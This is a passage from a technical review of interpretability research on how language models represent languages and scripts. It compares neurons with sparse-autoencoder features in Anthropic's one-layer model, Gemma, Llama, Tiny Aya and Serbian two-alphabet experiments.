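For the third test, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and held the feature at its highest observed value. The model produced Arabic script instead of the expected numbers, which matched the feature's interpretation. This test shows the feature's effect on script, but a one-layer model writes too poorly to show whether a feature can make a model write good Arabic.

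### The closest neuron

Bricken and colleagues looked for a matching neuron in several ways. They first checked the 20 texts that most strongly activate each of the 512 neurons. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 texts. One of those texts was in Arabic, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic script.

The feature's direction is also spread across many neurons. The direction has length 1, so a feature identical to one neuron would have a single coefficient of 1 and zeros elsewhere. The Arabic feature has 27 coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three largest are negative. The feature therefore depends partly on certain neurons being less active than usual, and a search for neurons that switch on for Arabic would miss them. Kojima and colleagues later found something similar in BLOOM, where most of the neurons that mattered for Chinese were ones whose activation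 drops.

The neuron whose activation correlates best with the feature's, neuron 489, responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of the text that activates it. The tokens it promotes most include Russian and Korean ones. Its effect on Arabic tokens is very slightly positive on average and negative for some of them.

Bricken and colleagues see this as languages sharing neurons in superposition, but they also give an example in which sharing a neuron lowers the loss even without superposition. Suppose a text is in one of four equally common contexts, each of which determines a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only in the first context, the model must split its prediction evenly among three tokens whenever the neuron is off, and the average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron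 is on in the first two contexts, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the shared neuron.

The result reverses when one context is much more common than the other three. If those three are equally common, a neuron that separates the common context from them gives the lower loss once the common context exceeds 40 percent of the text. If the common context is English, such a neuron would in effect mark "not English", which is roughly what neuron 489 does.

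### Hebrew, and a second model

The results for the Hebrew feature are similar, though it correlates less strongly with its proxy. Its strong activations are highly specific to Hebrew, but it also responds weakly to other languages with non-Latin scripts. A second feature, active on the token that begins most Hebrew letters, may account for some of the Hebrew that the first misses.

To check whether these features were specific to one training run, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data with a different random seed, and trained a separate dictionary for it. Both features had close counterparts in the second dictionary.

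| | Arabic feature | Hebrew feature |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the script proxy | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Most correlated neuron | 489 | 489 |
| Neurons with the script among their top examples | one, with a single example | none |
| Correlation with the best match in the second model | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Across the whole dictionary, the median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The logit effects of the two Arabic features are less correlated, at only 0.23. Both features clearly promote Arabic tokens, but their small effects on other tokens look like unrelated noise, as expected from superposition.

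### How far the result extends

This case shows that a network can carry a clear signal for a script even when no single neuron reveals it. The neurons still contain the signal collectively, because the feature is a weighted sum of their activations with a threshold, so it is available to any method that combines enough of them. Later neuron methods select hundreds or thousands of neurons at a time, and a group of that size is a much stronger baseline than neuron 489.

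The size of the model also matters. With only 512 neurons for everything it represents, the model is unlikely to have one dedicated to a script that makes up 0.13 percent of its text. The smallest Pythia model has more than 20 times as many neurons, including some for French and German. Bricken and colleagues mention a French and a German feature in their smallest dictionary, but they did not run the full set of tests on either. Testing those features would have been more informative about language than testing the Arabic-script feature, since French and German share most of their letters with English.

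They chose Arabic and Hebrew because the distinctive characters make the proxy easy to build, and they describe their detailed examples as cherry-picked for ease of analysis. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a feature's description well supported only if the feature stays off for hard negatives, which are examples that resemble the target but don't fit the description. Persian and Urdu are the obvious hard negatives for a feature described as "Arabic", and this feature responds to both. "Arabic script" is therefore the accurate description. Experiments that rewrite a language in another script are needed to separate responses to the language from responses to its script.

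### Interpretability scores for typical features

Bricken and colleagues also compared randomly chosen features and neurons. One of the researchers, who did not know which was which, rated 162 of them on a 14-point scale, using examples from the whole range of activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means the rater usually couldn't even guess what a neuron represented.

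"Towards Monosemanticity" repeated the comparison with Anthropic's Claude as the judge. Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from sample texts, then used it to predict the unit's activation on new ones. Its predictions were much better for features than for neurons. Claude also had to identify which tokens each unit promotes, a task where guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. It averaged 74 percent for features and 58 percent for neurons.

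Anthropic obtained a similar result in a full-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, used automated ratings to compare 100 random features with 100 random neurons. The features were rated more interpretable and more specific on average.

The size of the gap depends on how the test weights its examples. Features are inactive on nearly all tokens, so Bricken and colleagues included many texts that activate them. When they reweighted the examples to match how often each kind occurs, many features' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. They attribute this to features activating so rarely that even a low rate of false positives in Claude's predictions outweighs the correct ones.

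The choice of neuron baseline also matters. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping only about the 64 strongest neuron activations in a layer at each token. When they filtered neurons in a similar way, the best neurons classified texts at least as well as the best transcoder features in all eight models they tested. Such filtering would probably improve the neurons' scores in the one-layer model, but it is unlikely to reveal an Arabic neuron, because almost no neuron has Arabic among its strongest activations.

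In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for using the entries of the MLP block's output as the baseline instead of its actual neurons. On English subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, switching to neurons cut the number of units needed to reproduce the model's behaviour about 100-fold. A better method for choosing the neurons closed the remaining gap between them and sparse-autoencoder features. The criticism doesn't apply to the Arabic-script comparison, because Bricken and colleagues did use actual neurons.

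### Scores on randomized models and dictionaries

A more basic objection is that a high interpretability score may be weak evidence of what the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. The resulting features had a higher median score on Claude's activation test than those of the trained model. Many of them responded to one token wherever it appeared, which is easy to explain and predict. Human raters still scored the trained model's features higher, and Claude's accuracy on promoted tokens fell to chance for the shuffled model.

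In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that the problem extends to much larger models. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The automated scores for the trained and random models overlapped at the largest size, although a gap remained at the smallest. In deeper layers, however, the trained models' features responded to a wider variety of tokens, while the random models' features still responded to only one or a few.

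This objection is especially strong for script features. Arabic text is made up of relatively few tokens, and even a random model's activations depend on the current token, so a dictionary for a random model could well include an Arabic-script feature. But there would be no reason to expect that feature to make further Arabic text more likely. The tests of the Arabic feature's effect on the trained model's predictions are therefore better evidence than the 81 percent figure that the model uses the feature.

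In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the dictionary. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. That still allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so the restriction is looser than it sounds. On Gemma 2 2B, these features had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for normal training. In a stricter version, which fixed the pattern of inputs that each feature detects, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7.

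Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well the single best feature for a concept classifies texts, on a set of tasks that includes language identification. Average accuracy was 0.70 for a dictionary with random, fixed output directions, the same as for a normally trained one. They point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Finding one feature that separates French from other text is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has isolated French.

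## How selective language features are in Gemma and Llama

Researchers usually find language features in full-sized models by running similar text in several languages through the model and looking for features that are active in only one. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared features' average activations across languages in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Andrylie and colleagues counted how often each feature is active in Llama 3.2 1B and repeated part of the work on Gemma 2. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) compared text in a single language with sequences of random tokens.

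| Study | Models | Where the dictionaries attach | Languages | Text used to find the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | residual stream | 10 | 100 sentences per language |
| Andrylie and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B | MLP output | 15 | 1,000 to 3,000 examples per language |
| Wong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 1B and 4B | residual stream | 5 for the analysis, 12 for steering | 100 sentences per language, plus random tokens |

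The dictionaries are Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and EleutherAI's set, all of which are public. All three studies take sentences from FLORES, a collection of English sentences with translations into about 200 languages. The sentences have the same content in every language, so a feature that responds to football or dates should be about equally active in all of them.

### Ranking features by average activation

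Deng and colleagues used English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Arabic. For feature $s$ and language $L$, let $\mu_s^L$ be the feature's average activation over all tokens in that language, and let $\gamma_s^L$ be the mean of its averages in the other nine. Their score is the difference:

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L.$$

They ranked all the features in a layer by this score for each language. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the top four features for each language score far above a randomly chosen feature, whose score is too small to see on their chart. For most languages, the top feature scores well above the others, and for some languages the second also has a high score. The pattern is similar in other layers and in the other two models.

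A random feature is an easy baseline to beat because most features are off on nearly every token. The steep drop in scores after the first one or two features is better evidence of selectivity, because the top scores would probably be closer together if the ranking mostly reflected chance.

However, a high $\nu$ doesn't guarantee that a feature is exclusive to one language. Suppose one feature averages 60 on Spanish and zero on everything else, so its score for Spanish is 60. Another averages 90 on both Spanish and Portuguese and zero on the other eight languages. Its $\gamma$ for Spanish is $90/9 = 10$, so its score is 80. The second feature ranks higher for Spanish even though it doesn't distinguish Spanish from Portuguese. LAPE, the entropy score from the neuron studies, would reverse the order if the second feature is active equally often in both languages. The first feature would score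 zero, the best possible score, and the second would score $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

### A foreign noun in a Spanish sentence

A feature with a high score could be responding only to common Spanish tokens. To test this, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write simple sentences ending in a noun, and replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. An English sentence about a museum visit, for example, might end in "galería" instead of "gallery". They then measured the language features at the noun, both in the sentence and on its own.

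In Gemma 2 2B, a French or Korean noun on its own barely activates the Spanish features. When Spanish text comes before it, the same noun activates them more, though still less than a Spanish noun does. The Spanish text also makes the French features less active on the French noun and the Korean features less active on the Korean noun. These changes are larger in deeper layers, and larger for French than for Korean.

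The noun is the same in both conditions, so a feature that depended only on the current token would not change. The features must also depend on the earlier words, whose information reaches the noun's position through attention. By contrast, the features that Heap and colleagues found in deeper layers of randomized models respond to only one or a few tokens.

Deng and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger for French because French resembles Spanish. Spelling could also explain it, since a French noun often looks like its Spanish equivalent, while the Korean alphabet identifies the language. The test used only five sentences per language, and a noun on its own is an unusual input for a model. Still, the effect has the same direction for Japanese and Thai beginnings and in the other two models.

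### How SAE-LAPE changes the filters

LAPE needs changes to work on sparse features. It uses the 95th percentile of all firing rates as a minimum to remove rarely active units, but most sparse features are active so rarely that this threshold would remove almost nothing. The entropy score can't filter out rarely active features on its own either, because a feature active on only three tokens, all Thai, would get a perfect score.

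Andrylie and colleagues therefore replaced the filters. Their method, SAE-LAPE, works in three steps:

1. Keep a feature only if there is at least one language in which it is active on more than 10 percent of tokens and in at least 98 percent of examples.
2. Assign it to every language in which its activation rate is at least half of its highest rate.
3. Call it language-specific if step 2 gives it only one language.

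Across 15 languages, this method identified 540 language-specific features among about 2.1 million in Llama 3.2 1B, or roughly one in 3,900. Another 503 features passed the frequency filter but belonged to two or more languages.

The 540 features work out to an average of 2.25 per language in each of the model's 16 layers. That is close to the one or two dominant features that Deng and colleagues found, even though the two studies used different scores, models and places in the layer. The features are spread unevenly across layers and languages. Most are in the middle and late layers, and Russian has 26 while German has 13. Features shared by two to eight languages also tend to be in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine or more are mostly in the early and middle layers.

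### A Turkish feature that responds to Romance verbs

Some of the 540 features respond most strongly to languages other than the one they are assigned to. One in layer 10 counts as Turkish because it is active on 64 percent of Turkish tokens, but it responds most strongly to verb endings in Romance languages such as Italian. A Japanese feature in layer 8 responds most strongly to pieces of Bulgarian words, especially relative pronouns, and a Vietnamese feature in layer 5 responds most strongly to Romanian place names.

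This is partly due to the selection rule. The Turkish feature has a LAPE score of 2.10, where the maximum for 15 languages is 2.71. A feature equally active in about eight languages would have the same score. The Turkish feature still counts as language-specific because no other language reaches half of its Turkish activation rate. Even a feature active on 64 percent of Turkish tokens and 31 percent of tokens in each of the other fourteen languages would pass, with a score of 2.68.

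The dictionary's training text may be another cause, since it includes French, Spanish and Italian but not Turkish. The autoencoder may have learned this feature from Romance verbs, and Turkish text may activate it because Turkish verbs also carry endings for tense and person. If so, "Turkish" is a poor description of the feature, even though Turkish activates it.

Features that respond to country names show a related problem. One Thai feature activates most strongly on the word "Thailand" in several languages, but it is also active on 82 percent of Thai tokens. The Portuguese feature that responds to "Brazil" is active on 52 percent of Portuguese tokens. These features seem to combine a strong response to a country's name with a weak response to a language. Counting all activations above zero reveals the response to the language, which is easy to miss when looking only at the strongest examples.

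This also affects automated explanations. Andrylie and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe each feature from the 40 examples that activated it most strongly, then tested whether a model could use the description to predict which new sentences activate the feature. The description of the Thai feature mentioned only the country's name. A model using it produced no false positives but identified only 8 percent of the sentences that activate the feature. Across languages, precision averaged 0.85 and recall averaged 0.64.

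A feature that measures as language-specific can still mix several things, which is the usual criticism of single neurons. Features may do this less often than neurons, but this study doesn't measure how often.

### Identifying the language of a text

Andrylie and colleagues also compared features with neurons directly, by using each to identify the language of a text. Their feature-based classifier gives a language one point each time a feature specific to that language is active on a token, then picks the language with the most points. They built a second classifier the same way from LAPE neurons, and compared both with fastText, a standard text classifier. The texts came from WiLI-2018, a collection of Wikipedia passages.

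In Llama 3.2 1B, the features did slightly worse than fastText, and the neurons did badly. The results for Gemma 2 are mixed:

| | Features, 2B | Neurons, 2B | Features, 9B | Neurons, 9B | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 languages | 92.4% | 89.8% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 98.3% |
| The 14 other than English | 98.3% | 96.1% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| English only | 9.8% | 1.6% | 0% | 9.6% | 100% |

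The figures are the share of texts whose language the classifier identified correctly, and the middle row averages the reported results for the fourteen languages. Without English, features and neurons in the 9B model perform almost the same as each other and as fastText. English accounts for nearly all of the overall gap to fastText. The 9B model's feature classifier identified no English texts correctly, and more than half of the texts it labelled Turkish were in another language.

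The scoring probably explains most of this bias. A language with more features has more chances to earn points, and English has the fewest features of the 15 languages in both Gemma models. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse in Gemma because its JumpReLU dictionaries, unlike the TopK ones for Llama 3.2 1B, don't limit how many features can be active at once.

Even so, the Llama classifier made a similar mistake. It labelled a German sentence about the chess player Olga Girya as Russian because the sentence also gives her name in Cyrillic. One of the Russian features is active on the name in both alphabets. Russian also has twice as many features as German, so its score can rise faster.

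The scoring may also understate how well neurons identify languages. LAPE often assigns one neuron to several languages, and the classifier counts a gate value barely above zero as a full point. A classifier that learned a weight and a threshold for each neuron would probably do much better. In the smallest Pythia model, a threshold on one neuron was enough to separate German from English. The Llama result therefore shows that features are easier to use as they are, but the neurons may contain just as much information about the language.

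### Filtering out features with random tokens

The methods above need text in several languages, but Wong and colleagues wanted one that needs only the target language. This is difficult because many features active in every Portuguese sentence have nothing to do with Portuguese. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one feature is active on 88 percent of all tokens, and another responds to headings and punctuation.

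Their solution, LangFIR, uses random tokens to find these general features. For each of 100 sentences in the target language, they generate a sequence of about the same length by drawing tokens at random from the model's vocabulary. For each feature $j$ they then compute $\rho_j^{\text{lang}}$, the share of sentences in which the feature is active on at least one token, and $\rho_j^{\text{rand}}$, the same share for the random sequences. The language-specific features are those that reach a threshold $\tau$ on the sentences but not on the random sequences:

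$$S_{\text{spec}} = \{j : \rho_j^{\text{lang}} \ge \tau\} \setminus \{j : \rho_j^{\text{rand}} \ge \tau\}.$$

In the main analysis, $\tau$ is 1, so a feature must be active in all 100 sentences. Almost every feature that meets this condition is also active in all 100 random sequences, so the filter removes it. Fewer than five features per language usually remain in the layer examined, which is about nine tenths of the way through the model. The result is stable with about 100 or more sentences, and with thresholds of 0.8 or higher.

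This filter can miss features that respond to grammatical text in any language, because random tokens don't form sentences. Such a feature could end up in the "specific" set of every language. Wong and colleagues checked for this by measuring each language's strongest remaining feature on English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese text. For the four languages other than English, the feature was strongly active on its own language and close to zero on the rest, so those features don't respond to grammatical text in general. But the check provides little evidence about sharing between closely related languages, because no two of the five are as close as Portuguese and Spanish.

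LangFIR finds the most features in the earliest and latest layers, whereas SAE-LAPE finds few in the early layers. LangFIR's early features are only weakly active. Wong and colleagues take the stronger activations in late layers as a sign that language information concentrates there, but some of the increase may simply be due to the residual stream, which usually grows in magnitude with depth.

### Why English has few features

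English is an exception in all three studies. Deng and colleagues left it out of their later experiments because it often behaves differently from other languages. In Wong and colleagues' analysis, English consistently has fewer features than the other languages, and its strongest feature has an average activation near zero. In Llama 3.2 1B, the English features have the least accurate descriptions. They score 0.59 in the test on whole sentences, compared with 0.86 for German and 0.5 for guessing.

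Wong and colleagues suggest that these models represent general concepts in a partly English form, which makes it hard for an autoencoder to separate English from the concepts. Two English features in layer 15 of Llama 3.2 1B fit Andrylie and colleagues' suggestion that English features are finer-grained. One responds most strongly to conversation and stories, and the other to dates, lists and other elements of factual writing. However, both are active somewhere in nearly every English example, so they don't divide English into two separate kinds of text.

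LangFIR may also remove English features by mistake. The vocabularies of these models contain many English words and word pieces, so a random sequence almost always includes some. A feature that responds to English words would then be active in every random sequence, and the filter would discard it as a general feature. One of Wong and colleagues' results suggests this happens, because the features that their method doesn't assign to any language are noticeably more active on English than on the other four languages.

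Another possibility is that the model treats English as the default and represents it by the absence of any signal for another language, much as neuron 489 in Anthropic's one-layer model came close to marking "not English". A sparse autoencoder can't have a feature for an absence unless some direction in the activations corresponds to it.

*Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* examined Gemma 2 2B in English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and found features specific to each language, including English. But English seems to lack a single strong feature that stays active throughout a text. Detecting or removing English would therefore require a different approach from the one that works for Thai.

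### Features shared by related languages

In layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two Spanish features. $\nu$ makes this overlap likely, because a feature that is strongly active in two of ten languages loses little of its score in either.

Feature sharing follows language families more generally. Among features that belong to more than one language, Andrylie and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of languages as the number of features both have divided by the number that either has. The Romance languages overlap heavily, as do Russian and Bulgarian. English is closest to German. Chinese, Japanese and Korean overlap moderately.

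Not all of this should count as a failure of the autoencoders. A model might well represent "Romance language" as a separate concept, because French and Spanish share many word endings and constructions. A dictionary with one feature for Romance languages and another for French would then describe the model accurately. The top French feature would identify the language, and the second would identify its family.

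The shared feature is a problem in practice, though, because removing the top two French features in those layers also removes a major Spanish one. Removing only the top French feature avoids this but leaves more of the French signal in place.

### How sparsity breaks up a language feature

A sparse autoencoder learns to describe each token with as few features as possible. A language feature fits this goal badly because it should be active on every token of a text. In a TopK dictionary with 32 active features per token, a feature for French would take up one of those 32 places on every token of French text. Andrylie and colleagues say that such very frequent features are sometimes harder to interpret, but they also cite an argument that these features reflect signals that really are present on many tokens.

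Autoencoders can use fewer active features by combining a word's language with another property in a single feature. Suppose the activation at the French word "les" consists of a French direction and a plural-article direction, perpendicular to each other and each with strength 1. Two separate features can reconstruct it with activations that add up to 2. A single feature along the sum of the two directions needs an activation of only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. This lowers an L1 penalty, and in a TopK dictionary it frees one of the 32 places for active features. Training therefore favours a feature for "les" that already includes French, and the general French feature can stay off at that word.

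Researchers call it absorption when a specific feature takes over some of the cases a general feature would cover, so that the general one unexpectedly fails to activate on them. The Arabic-script feature in Anthropic's one-layer model may be an example, since it was inactive on the definite article "al-", where another Arabic feature was active. Splitting is a related effect in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. The two English features in layer 15 could be the result of splitting, but checking this would require a comparison with a smaller dictionary.

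Both effects make the counts in this section hard to interpret. A feature that is active only on "les" would get a low $\nu$, because its average over all French tokens is small. It would fail SAE-LAPE's 10 percent rule, and LangFIR would miss it because not every French sentence contains the word. So all three methods can find a general French feature with gaps and overlook the features that fill those gaps. None of the three studies measured how common this is. "Fewer than five features" is best read as the number of broad French features in a layer, and many more could carry some information about French.

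### A model built for many languages

Gemma and Llama learned mostly from English text, so their features may not be typical. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* (2026) examines a 3.35-billion-parameter model designed for more than 70 languages. The model comes in a balanced version, called Global, and three regional versions. The researchers trained a 16,384-feature autoencoder for each version, at layer 28 of 36, on a balanced mix of 61 languages.

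They called a feature language-specific if at least 60 percent of its activity was in one language, and script-specific if at least half was in one writing system. Features that were active broadly across scripts counted as universal. The results for the Global version are:

| Type of feature | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 12,504 | 76% |
| Mixed | 2,640 | 16% |
| Script-specific | 975 | 6% |
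| Language-specific | 226 | 1.4% |

The first version of this count was badly skewed toward Irish. An average Irish token activates about 645 of the autoencoder's features, compared with 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati, so many features passed the 60 percent mark for Irish almost automatically. Irish accounted for 752 of the 941 language-specific features. The researchers then gave every language the same total activity before calculating the shares, which reduced the number to 226.

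Irish still has 93 of those 226 features, and Irish and Welsh together have 52 percent. Of the 61 languages, 40 have one language-specific feature or none. Cohere Labs doesn't know why Irish activates so many features. Across all the languages, the differences in feature count don't follow how finely the tokenizer splits the text, but Cohere Labs can't rule out that explanation for Irish.

The same distortion could affect other studies that compare activation rates across languages. The fixed limit on active features in EleutherAI's dictionaries largely prevents it, but Gemma Scope's dictionaries have no such limit.

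By these figures, training a model for many languages doesn't give each language many features of its own. Excluding Irish and Welsh, Tiny Aya averages slightly under two per language, similar to Llama 3.2 1B. But the definitions differ too much for a direct comparison. SAE-LAPE accepts only features that are active in nearly every example, while Tiny Aya's language-specific features include narrow ones, such as those for a Javanese relative pronoun and Nepali verb endings. The 60 percent rule is also harder to meet with 61 languages, because a feature that two related languages use equally can't reach 60 percent in either. A fair test would apply the same method to Tiny Aya and a mostly English model of similar size.

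The researchers also checked whether Tiny Aya's Thai features are more active when its Thai answers are better. One answer, in grammatical Thai, described Ayutthaya, Thailand's former capital, as an Indian television actress. Across 30 answers, the correlation between feature activity and answer quality was only 0.05. With so few answers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.31 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The features became clearly less active in only one answer, the one in which the model switched to another language.

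## Language or script: experiments that change the writing and keep the words

A unit that activates on Hindi but not on English, French or Chinese may be responding to Hindi, or only to the letters of Devanagari, its usual script. LAPE doesn't distinguish between these. If Hindi is the only Devanagari language in the comparison, a unit that detects Devanagari letters gets a perfect score. The same problem arises with Thai, Korean and any other language that has its own script. Dictionaries do contain script detectors, such as the Arabic-script feature in Anthropic's one-layer model. Researchers can separate the two explanations by writing the same sentences in another script and checking which units still respond.

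### Hindi in Latin letters

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues ran this test in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They took 997 sentences from FLORES+ in Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Spanish and English. They used software to transliterate the languages with non-Latin scripts into Latin letters, once with diacritics (accents and similar marks) and once without. For each version, they selected neurons with LAPE and features with SAE-LAPE, then compared the selections.

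Their measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the same ratio of shared to total units that Andrylie and colleagues used to compare languages:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose 100 neurons are selected for Hindi in Devanagari, 80 for romanized Hindi, and 30 for both. The two sets together contain $100 + 80 - 30 = 150$ neurons, so $J = 30/150 = 0.2$. This is lower than the fraction of either set that is shared, which is 37.5 percent for the romanized set. If two sets have the same size, a Jaccard index of 0.3 means that they share 46 percent of their members.

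For the non-Latin languages, the overlap between the units selected for native and romanized text was typically below 0.3, for both neurons and features. The overlap between the units selected for romanized text and those for English was close to zero. Even removing the diacritics from romanized text changed much of the selection.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the neuron overlap rises to about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16 and then falls, while the feature overlap stays low and flat throughout. Verma and colleagues describe the selected sets as nearly disjoint, which fits the features better than the middle-layer neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap rises in the middle layers for both neurons and features, so the flat curve isn't a general property of sparse features.

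### Two other explanations for the low overlap

One possibility is that the models can't read the romanized text. A model that doesn't recognise a sentence as Japanese has no reason to activate its Japanese units. Verma and colleagues checked this by having the models translate both versions into English and scoring how close each translation was in meaning to a reference (BERTScore):

| Language | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanized | Gemma 2 9B, native | Gemma 2 9B, romanized |
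|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The paper concludes that the larger models understand romanized text but process it with separate units. The Russian scores support this, but the Japanese scores don't. The paper emphasises that the overlap remains low in larger models, but the average more than doubles as the models' understanding improves, from about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B to about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. For sets of equal size, this means the proportion of shared members rises from about 20 to 40 percent.

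The selection rule may also exaggerate the difference. A LAPE score depends on the other languages in the comparison, and romanization changes the text of most of those too. Fixed thresholds can also exaggerate small changes. With SAE-LAPE's 10 percent minimum, a feature active on 12 percent of tokens in Devanagari and 9 percent in Latin letters would count as lost.

Romanization leaves English text practically unchanged, yet the paper's later experiments include a set of English neurons that it classes as selected only for native text. Those neurons probably weren't selected after romanization because the text in the other languages had changed. The same effect could account for part of the low overlap in Hindi or Russian, but the paper doesn't measure how much.

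### Shuffling the words

A second experiment shuffled the words within each sentence and kept the script unchanged. Most language-associated units stayed the same, with an average overlap of about 0.60. The overlap often exceeded 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the Cyrillic languages. In Llama 3.2 1B, several Latin-script languages lost more of their features than of their neurons, which suggests that some of those features respond to short sequences of words. In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap was high for features as well.

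The stability of Korean and Russian, which use spaces between words, is better evidence than that of Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Those three languages don't separate words with spaces, so a procedure that splits text at spaces would leave most of their sentences nearly intact.

Verma and colleagues take the stability as a sign that the units depend more on surface form than on syntax. But shuffled French is still French, so a unit that represented the language itself should also stay active on it. The shuffling test therefore rules out units that need correct word order, but it can't show whether the remaining units respond to the language or to its script or vocabulary.

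### Which neurons the model needs

The researchers then changed sets of neurons in all layers at once and measured perplexity on 100 examples per language. They set the neurons from the shuffling test to zero. For those from the romanization test, they replaced the activations on Hindi with the neurons' averages on English, and the other way round. The figures below are perplexity relative to the unmodified model, so 2 means that it doubled:

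| Neurons changed | Hindi, Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi, Llama 3 8B | English, Llama 3.2 1B | English, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected in both normal and shuffled text | 2.79 | 4.35 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Selected only in normal text | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Selected in both native and romanized text | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Selected only in native text | 0.31 | 7.74 | 1.50 | 0.82 |

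Random sets of the same size changed perplexity by at most 6 percent in these tests. In many cases the model stopped writing Hindi and continued in fluent English, which it predicts more easily, so the value of 0.31 doesn't mean that it got better at Hindi.

For Hindi, the neurons that are stable under word shuffling clearly matter. Without them, Llama 3.2 1B sometimes starts a word in Devanagari and finishes it in Latin letters. The neurons that are stable under romanization have little effect in either Llama model, while those specific to native-script text have a large effect. The paper concludes in its main text that generation depends most on units that are stable under changes of script or word order. However, its Llama results support this only for word order, and the paper says in an appendix that script-related neurons are the most important.

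This is evidence against a script-independent Hindi neuron, because the neurons selected in both scripts are the best candidates for one. However, the comparison doesn't control for set size. With an overlap this low, the shared set must be much smaller than the native-only set, so it would probably have a smaller effect anyway.

The results for Gemma 2 2B are harder to interpret. Replacing the Hindi neurons shared by both scripts more than doubled perplexity, and replacing the native-only ones lowered it. In the shuffling test, setting random neurons to zero multiplied perplexity by between 0.15 and 3.15. When random neurons have effects that large, a difference between the chosen sets means little. The researchers ran these interventions only on neurons, so the results don't show whether the model depends on script-bound features.

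The units selected in both scripts seem to carry information beyond script. Verma and colleagues tested how well each unit's average activation predicts a language's family, syntax and sound system, and these units did best. But some high scores would arise by chance, because the study tested so few languages and took the best scores from many properties.

### Serbian in two alphabets

Serbian allows a cleaner test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a fixed mapping converts one into the other. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) compared the Latin and Cyrillic versions in five Gemma 3 models, using Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with 65,536 features. Karne used 30 Serbian sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, recorded every feature active at the last token of each sentence, and compared the sets with the Jaccard index.

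Across all models, the same sentence in the two alphabets had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different alphabets. Model size makes a large difference:

| Sentences compared | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Serbian sentence and its paraphrase, both Latin | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, both Latin | 0.49 | 0.21 |
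| Unrelated Serbian sentences, both Cyrillic | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated sentences, Latin Serbian and English | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Unrelated sentences, Cyrillic Serbian and English | 0.25 | 0.16 |

In the 27B model, changing the alphabet removes fewer features than rewording the sentence, but in the 270M model it removes more. Karne nevertheless presents the 27B result as a general finding.

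The unrelated sentences are the most relevant to language identity because they share no content. In the 27B model, two unrelated Serbian sentences overlap about as much in different alphabets as in the same one. A Serbian sentence overlaps less with an English one, by the same amount whether the Serbian is in Latin or Cyrillic letters. This suggests that a few features respond to Serbian in either alphabet, though the overlap between Serbian sentences is only 0.05 higher than the overlap with English, and the result comes from 30 sentences.

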